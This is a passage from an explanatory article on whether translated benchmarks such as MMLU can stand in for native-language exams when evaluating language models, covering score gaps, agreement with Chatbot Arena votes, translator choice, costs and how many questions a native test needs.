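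This comparison concerns the level of scores. Four models are too few to show whether the two tests would rank models differently, and the Korean law exams may also be harder. But a company that wants to know whether a model can pass a Korean law exam needs to know the level of its score.

Even in medicine, a translated test can rank models correctly but give a wrong estimate of their scores on a native one. In Molavi and colleagues' tests, the best small model scored 52.0% on the translated Swedish questions and 64.8% on the larger native set. A translated medical test would also omit local rules, such as those in the law part of the Korean pharmacist exam.

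### Agreement with users' votes

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to translated tests. It compares how 30 models rank on various tests with how they rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. In Chinese, the native CMMLU correlated with the user ranking at 0.68, and two translated versions of MMLU at 0.47 and 0.49. Wu and colleagues conclude that translation is not enough and that localised tests are crucial.

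The evidence for this is thin, because the only native test in the comparison is CMMLU, which covers one language. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.72, which includes CMMLU's 0.68. The difference is more reliable than the interval suggests, because the same 30 models took both tests.

Two other translated tests also predicted users' votes in Chinese better than CMMLU did. The science test ARC reached 0.82, and the mathematics test MGSM reached 0.86. For predicting votes, a test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether its questions are native.

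The results do not really contradict those from the Nordic and Baltic languages, because they measure agreement with users' votes rather than with a native exam. Writing tasks were the most common requests in the user data that Wu and colleagues examined, and no multiple-choice exam tests writing. A translated MMLU could predict scores on a native exam almost perfectly even if both exams predicted users' votes poorly.

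### Other languages, translators and models

The seven pairings cover only northern Europe, and DeepL did all the translation. In a language such as Wolof, where translation quality is lower, a translated test might be a worse proxy for a native one. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that replacing human translations with Google's lowered every model's average score, but the two model rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The choice of translator may therefore affect scores more than rankings.

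In *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on native exams in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese and on translated MMLU. Scores on the native exams were about 9% more spread out overall, though not in Indonesian. A wider spread makes similar models easier to tell apart, but it does not show which ranking is better, since a test can also spread models out by measuring something irrelevant, such as whether they follow the answer format.

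The 29 models also exclude the leading closed models of late 2026. Those models differ much less in ability than a 360-million-parameter model and Llama 3.1 70B do, so rank agreement among them would probably be lower.

### Choosing between a translated and a native test

A translated test is usually enough to tell whether a new model is clearly better than an old one at subjects such as medicine, physics or mathematics. It can also show whether extra training in a language is working. Molavi and colleagues trained models on translated questions. The best one gained 28.5 points on the translated Swedish test and 43.5 points on the larger native one, so its progress was not limited to translated text.

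A native test is worth the effort when its answers depend on national law or other local knowledge, or when the score itself matters, such as when there is a pass mark. It also helps in choosing between a few strong models, since none of the seven translated tests had the same top three models as its native counterpart.

Translated exams are not always much cheaper than native ones. MMLU-ProX cost less than $3,000 per language, compared with about $14,000 for the first edition of KMMLU-Pro. A developer can save money by using a translated test to narrow the field to three or four models, then a small native test to choose among them.

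The native test can't be too small, though. Suppose two models differ by 5 points, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. The test would then need about 300 questions for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. The Korean bar exam in KMMLU-Pro has 150 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points, so a law firm choosing between two such models would need at least two years of exam papers.
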